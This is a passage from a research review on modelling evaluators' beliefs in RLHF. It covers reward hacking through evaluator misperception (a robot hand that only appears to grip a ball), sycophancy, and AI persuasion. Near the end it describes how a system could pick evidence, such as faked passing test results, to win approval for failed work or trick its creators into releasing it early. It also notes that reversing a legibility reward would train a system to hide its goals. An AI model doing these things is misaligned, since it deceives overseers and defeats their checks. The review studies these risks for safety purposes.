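where the angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. Both equations contain the same R. If developers know ε, they can use her feedback to find R, then use R and λ to calculate what she would have said had she known what happened. For simplicity, Lang and Forré assume that she can give each clip a numerical score.

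Suppose an evaluator of the robot hand cares about two features, whether the hand is gripping the ball and whether it is in front of the ball without gripping it. She watches two clips. The hand hovers in front of the ball in both, but she can see the gap between the hand and the ball only in the second.

| Clip | What happened (grip, in front) | What she believes (grip, in front) | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
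| No gap visible | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| Gap visible | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Developers who assume that she was right about both clips have two scores for the same behaviour. They may average them and value hovering at 5.5, and they learn nothing about gripping. Developers who know what she believed can write

1 × R(grip) + 0 × R(in front) = 10

0 × R(grip) + 1 × R(in front) = 1

A grip is therefore worth 10 and hovering is worth 1. Neither clip contains a grip, so the true return of both is 1, but the developers have still learned from her mistake how much she values a grip.

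The repair depends on getting ε right. Suppose the first clip only 70% convinced her, so that her belief was (0.7, 0.3) and she scored it 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. Developers who thought it had completely fooled her would conclude that she values a grip at 7.3 instead of 10. This error would do little harm, because they would still rank a grip above hovering. The error would be worse if the clip had not fooled her at all. If she noticed that the hand was only hovering in both clips and scored both at 1, those developers would conclude that she values a grip no more than hovering.

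### What the feedback leaves open

Even if developers know ε exactly, the feedback may fit several sets of values. Suppose the evaluator had seen only the first clip. Her score would show that a grip is worth 10, but hovering could be worth 1, −50 or 100, because she did not believe she was looking at a hovering hand. A system trained with the value of 100 would hover.

Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what remains undecided. Let R′ be a change to the evaluator's values that would leave all her scores the same, so that ⟨ε(o), R′⟩ = 0 for everything she saw. The ambiguity is the set of all changes ⟨λ(ξ), R′⟩ that such an R′ could make to the true returns. It vanishes if developers can write the real features of every possible trajectory as a weighted sum of her beliefs about the clips. In the table, her two beliefs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and weighted sums of these can give any combination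 of the two features.

She therefore does not have to be right about every clip, but her beliefs have to vary enough. In another of their examples, an evaluator judges computer code and cares about security vulnerabilities, among other things. If she never notices a vulnerability, her scores are consistent with a reward for adding them. Noticing one in a single piece of code removes the ambiguity, even if she misses another elsewhere, as long as the developers know which one she missed. More generally, an evaluator's feedback can show that a feature is bad only if she sometimes believes the feature is present.

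Knowing something about an evaluator's values in advance can also help. Lang and Forré describe a small grid containing a hand and a button, which an evaluator can see only from below, so she can't tell some positions from their mirror images. Her feedback would therefore fit a reward of 1 for pressing the button in one position and −1 for pressing it in the mirror image, since the two cancel out in her expectations. If developers can assume that she doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored, they can rule out such rewards and work out what she wants.

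### When developers do not know her features

Developers are unlikely to know exactly which features an evaluator has in mind, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement through what they call covering. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that the other can. If developers have a model that covers the evaluator's real one and leaves no ambiguity, they can infer the correct returns without knowing the evaluator's real model.

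For example, developers might record whether the fingers are touching the ball in a grip, whether the hand is just in front of it, and whether the hand is further in front. The evaluator doesn't distinguish between the last two. The developers' model still covers hers, because adding their last two features gives her "in front" feature, both for what happened and for what she believed. But the extra feature adds ambiguity. Neither of the two clips in the table shows what a hand further in front is worth, so the developers now need a third.

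Lang and Forré suggest that a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, could supply the features. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple linear patterns in the numbers inside such models. Developers would give the model what the evaluator saw and fit weights that predict her scores from the model's internal numbers. They would then give the model the full record of what happened and apply the same weights. For the robot hand, they would fit the weights using only the video and apply them to the simulator's record of where everything was.

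This might work if the evaluator's only problem is that information is missing from the video. It is harder if the model notices things in the video that she misses, since its internal numbers will then describe the scene better than her belief does. Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model told to imitate a mistaken person may give that person's answers while still representing the truth internally. GPT-4 also tended to answer from what was in the fridge rather than what the person believed was there, which is another reason for doubt.

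Their paper contains no experiments. They suggest first testing the method with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs the researchers already know, to see whether it recovers the right returns.

### Asking evaluators what happened, and watching them check

Developers can't infer ε from the scores alone, because a high score may mean either that an evaluator believes the hand is gripping the ball or that she sees the hand hovering and likes that. As in the umbrella problem, the developers need evidence about her belief that doesn't depend on what she values.

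One way to get it is to ask her, after she has scored a clip, for the percent chance that the hand was holding the ball. Asking before she scores it might make her look more carefully, and her score would then reflect a belief she would not otherwise have had. The developers could ask about a random sample of clips and train a model to predict her answers for the rest.

The developers could also watch whether the evaluator replays the clip. Suppose evaluators who believe the hand is gripping the ball replay it 10% of the time, and those who doubt it replay it 60% of the time. If the developers start out thinking the two beliefs are equally likely and she does not replay the clip, the probability that she believes the hand is gripping the ball rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. If she then says that the hand was gripping the ball, which believers say 90% of the time and doubters 20%, the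 probability rises to 91%. This assumes that, given her belief, her answer is independent of whether she replays the clip. If she is in a hurry, she may skip the replay and say "yes" whatever she believes, in which case 91% would be too high.

Lang and Forré take ε as given and test neither method. The studies below asked people what they believe about AI systems, but did not use the answers to correct a reward model in this way.

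Changing the evaluator's belief may be easier than modelling it. A second camera could show her the gap between the hand and the ball. Lang and Forré also cite work from 2022 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Better information leaves less for ε to correct, but evaluators will still miss things when the work is too difficult for them to judge.

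### Beliefs about what an AI system can do

An evaluator can know exactly what happened and still be wrong about what the system can do. For example, she might compare two clips of a car. In one it drives straight to its destination along the edge of a cliff, and in the other it takes a longer, safer road. If she thinks the car will always drive perfectly, she may prefer the first clip. A car that learns from her choice but drives imperfectly may go over the edge.

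Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build this belief into the model of her choices:

P(she prefers clip 1 to clip 2) = σ(α × (A(clip 1) − A(clip 2)))

Here A adds up the advantages of the actions in the clip. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the system's average behaviour, assuming the system then continues as she expects. Suppose a safe action leads to 0 points, while a risky one leads to a further choice that wins 10 points if correct and loses 10 if wrong. If she thinks the system will choose correctly 80% of the time, she will value the risky action at 6 points and prefer it. But if the system will choose correctly only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −2, and her preference will train the system to take the worse action.

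They also prove a limit on the damage. If δ is the largest gap between the value that she gives an action and the value that an ideal evaluator would give it, then

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount on future rewards. The best achievable return is the best that any set of choices between the same clips could produce. The proof assumes error-free choices and a simple system that obeys all of them. The guarantee is also loose when the future matters a lot, since with γ = 0.99 the formula multiplies δ by 100.

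In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid beside a cliff. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 points on average when the simulated evaluator knew this, and 3.47 when she thought it moved at random half the time. But the evaluator's having an accurate belief did not always lead to a higher score. An agent that moved at random 10% of the time earned 1.47 when she knew this and 3.11 when she thought it was perfect.

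Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about ability affect real people's choices. They showed one group a video of a self-driving car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, and another group a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but it was faster in one and more cautious in the other. The analysis used 46 people per group and included only the answers they were extremely confident about.

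People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person who had seen the safe car. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

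To check participants' beliefs, the researchers asked them for written comments on the car's skills, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10. Ratings were lower after the crash video, so the videos seem to have changed what people believed about the car. But a crash may also make people value caution more, whatever they think of the car, and the study can't fully separate this change in preference from the change in belief.

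Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about a system's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour at intervals during training. This takes little effort, so it is sensible even if the effect is small. However, evaluators may need technical knowledge to understand some limitations.

### Beliefs about what an AI system is trying to do

People who work alongside an AI system also form beliefs about its goals. Suppose a person and a robot need both a fire extinguisher and a hydrant to put out a fire. If the person sees the robot heading for the hydrant, she can fetch the extinguisher. The robot can plan for this if it has a model of how she interprets its movements.

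Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, built such a model and tested it with about 1,000 people. They assumed that a person infers the AI system's goal by inverse planning, revising her belief after each action she sees. To estimate the probability of each action for each goal, they trained a neural network on the moves of real players, rather than assuming that she expects the system to take the shortest path. The network predicted 79% of new players' moves, while a model of perfect players predicted 45%.

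People were poor at reading an AI system's goals. In a simple grid with two possible goals, 200 participants named the right one 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The belief model matched their answers 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a version that made the standard assumption of perfect play. However, always predicting that people would name the true goal would have matched their answers 59% of the time. This direct comparison of inferred and reported beliefs suggests that the model captured only a little of what individuals believed.

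The model was more useful for choosing how the AI system should act. Yu and colleagues trained systems with an extra reward for moving in ways the model predicted people would understand, and participants then identified the systems' goals much more accurately. In the main experiment, 400 people played 30 rounds each with one of five AI partners, earning points when both players reached the same kind of goal. The partner that took people's beliefs into account did significantly better than the other four. In one layout, it moved upward to signal it was heading for a star, and 10 of 12 people went to a star too. A partner trained only with copies of itself gave no clear signal, and 5 of 13 people matched its goal.

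In simulations, a system that modelled its partner's beliefs did better than one that modelled only behaviour, unless its model of the partner was wrong. With partners who tried to read the system's goal, the belief-modelling system scored 0.77 and the other scored 0.66. With partners who ignored the system's actions, the scores were 0.58 and 0.63.

As in the Lunar Lander study, good results do not prove that the estimated beliefs were accurate, since clear movements could help almost any partner. The extra reward makes a system's goal easier for people to infer, but reversing the reward's sign would train the system to hide its goal from them.

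### Absorbing what people know

Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 that a system able to infer human beliefs could absorb human knowledge at scale. They thought this would remove one of the main barriers to AI systems too powerful for humanity to stop. They were particularly concerned about systems that could read and understand large collections of text, because these might make all the knowledge on the internet usable.

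Language models have since learned a great deal from text without having to work out what each writer believed. The models that Suzgun and colleagues tested were much better at judging facts than at recognising users' false beliefs, which shows that the two abilities can differ widely. Restricting research on belief inference would therefore do little to stop AI systems from acquiring written knowledge.

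Belief inference could give AI systems access to knowledge that nobody has written down. The trauma surgeons who left out decision steps when they described an operation from memory presumably used those steps when they operated. A system that watched enough operations might recover the missing steps. This would help train surgeons, but the same method could collect expertise in dangerous subjects from people who never agreed to share it. How serious this danger is depends on how much important knowledge remains unwritten, which is hard to measure.

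### Telling people what they already believe

A system that can infer what someone believes can please them by agreeing. Researchers call this sycophancy, and RLHF can encourage it in the same way it encouraged the robot hand to hover. Suppose an evaluator wants correct answers but believes a false claim. She will prefer an answer that repeats the claim to one that corrects it, because she thinks the first is correct. Developers who assume she knows the claim is false will conclude that she prefers flattery to accuracy, and will train the model to flatter.

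OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. It later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this had helped weaken another reward that kept sycophancy in check. Lang and Forré's repair would help only with the part of the problem that came from false beliefs, and some users may have wanted agreement for its own sake.

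Sycophancy and models' failure to confirm that users hold false beliefs both come from confusing what the user believes with what is true, though the two errors may seem to conflict. A sycophantic model treats the user's belief as true. In the other error, the model responds with what is true when it should report what the user believes.

### Deceiving people by knowing what would convince them

Critch and Krueger also warned that a detailed model of a person could help a system work out what that person would have to see or hear to believe something false. This takes little extra work. Suppose an evaluator will approve a system's work if she is at least 90% sure that it succeeded, and the system estimates that she is 60% sure. It also estimates that a confident summary would double her odds and a page of passing test results would multiply them by ten. The summary would bring her to 75%,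 while the test results would bring her to 94%. If the work has failed, these estimates imply that faking the test results would win her approval but the summary alone would not. An honest system could use the same calculation to decide which real evidence to show her.

Critch and Krueger point out that such a system might only have to trick its creators into releasing it too early. Since ε describes what evaluators fail to notice, a model of it would be especially useful for this. Developers who build one to correct their training should therefore keep it away from the system they are training. Critch and Krueger raise a similar concern about detailed models of human thinking in general, because a company that had the models used in a safety test could tune its system to pass.

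*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuasion can be honest, since true arguments also change people's minds, but a system that can persuade has much of what it needs to deceive.

AI systems' ability to change beliefs may not come mainly from knowing what each person believes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study with almost 77,000 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training models to persuade and instructing them well increased their persuasiveness more than tailoring arguments to individuals did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. So far, the evidence that AI systems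 can change beliefs is stronger than the evidence that they need to infer those beliefs first. This could change if systems learn much more about individuals, for instance from months of conversation.

### Whether people know that a system is inferring their beliefs

When a system asks someone what they believe, the person can see the question and decline to answer, as some of the students interviewed by a language model did. A system that infers beliefs from behaviour doesn't have to tell the person it is doing so. Someone playing Lunar Lander shows what they think about gravity every time they press a key, and a doctor's prescriptions show what she thinks about her patients. Opting out is also much harder than declining to answer a question, because a doctor can't stop treating people just to keep her beliefs private.

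People who can see a question may still not know what a system will infer from their answer. When people told Park and colleagues' interviewer about their lives, they gave a language model enough information to predict their answers to questions the interviewer had not asked. A chatbot could also ask a casual question about someone's weekend to find out what they believe about something else. Meaningful consent would therefore have to cover the beliefs a system is meant to infer, as well as the words or actions it will record.

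Telling people that their behavior is recorded may make it less reliable as evidence of what they believe. An evaluator who knows that developers count her replays may replay every clip to look careful, and developers would then learn little about her doubts from her replays. This may tempt them to watch her secretly, but they could instead tell her in general terms what they record, and check a sample of their estimates by asking her what she believes.

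The developers could also show her the estimate. Telling her "You seem to think that the hand was holding the ball" lets her disagree, which protects her and gives them better data. Similarly, a system that inferred from Alice's prescription that she did not know about Charlie's allergy could show her that inference. If it was right, she would learn about the allergy before Charlie took the penicillin, and if it was wrong, she could explain why she had prescribed it.
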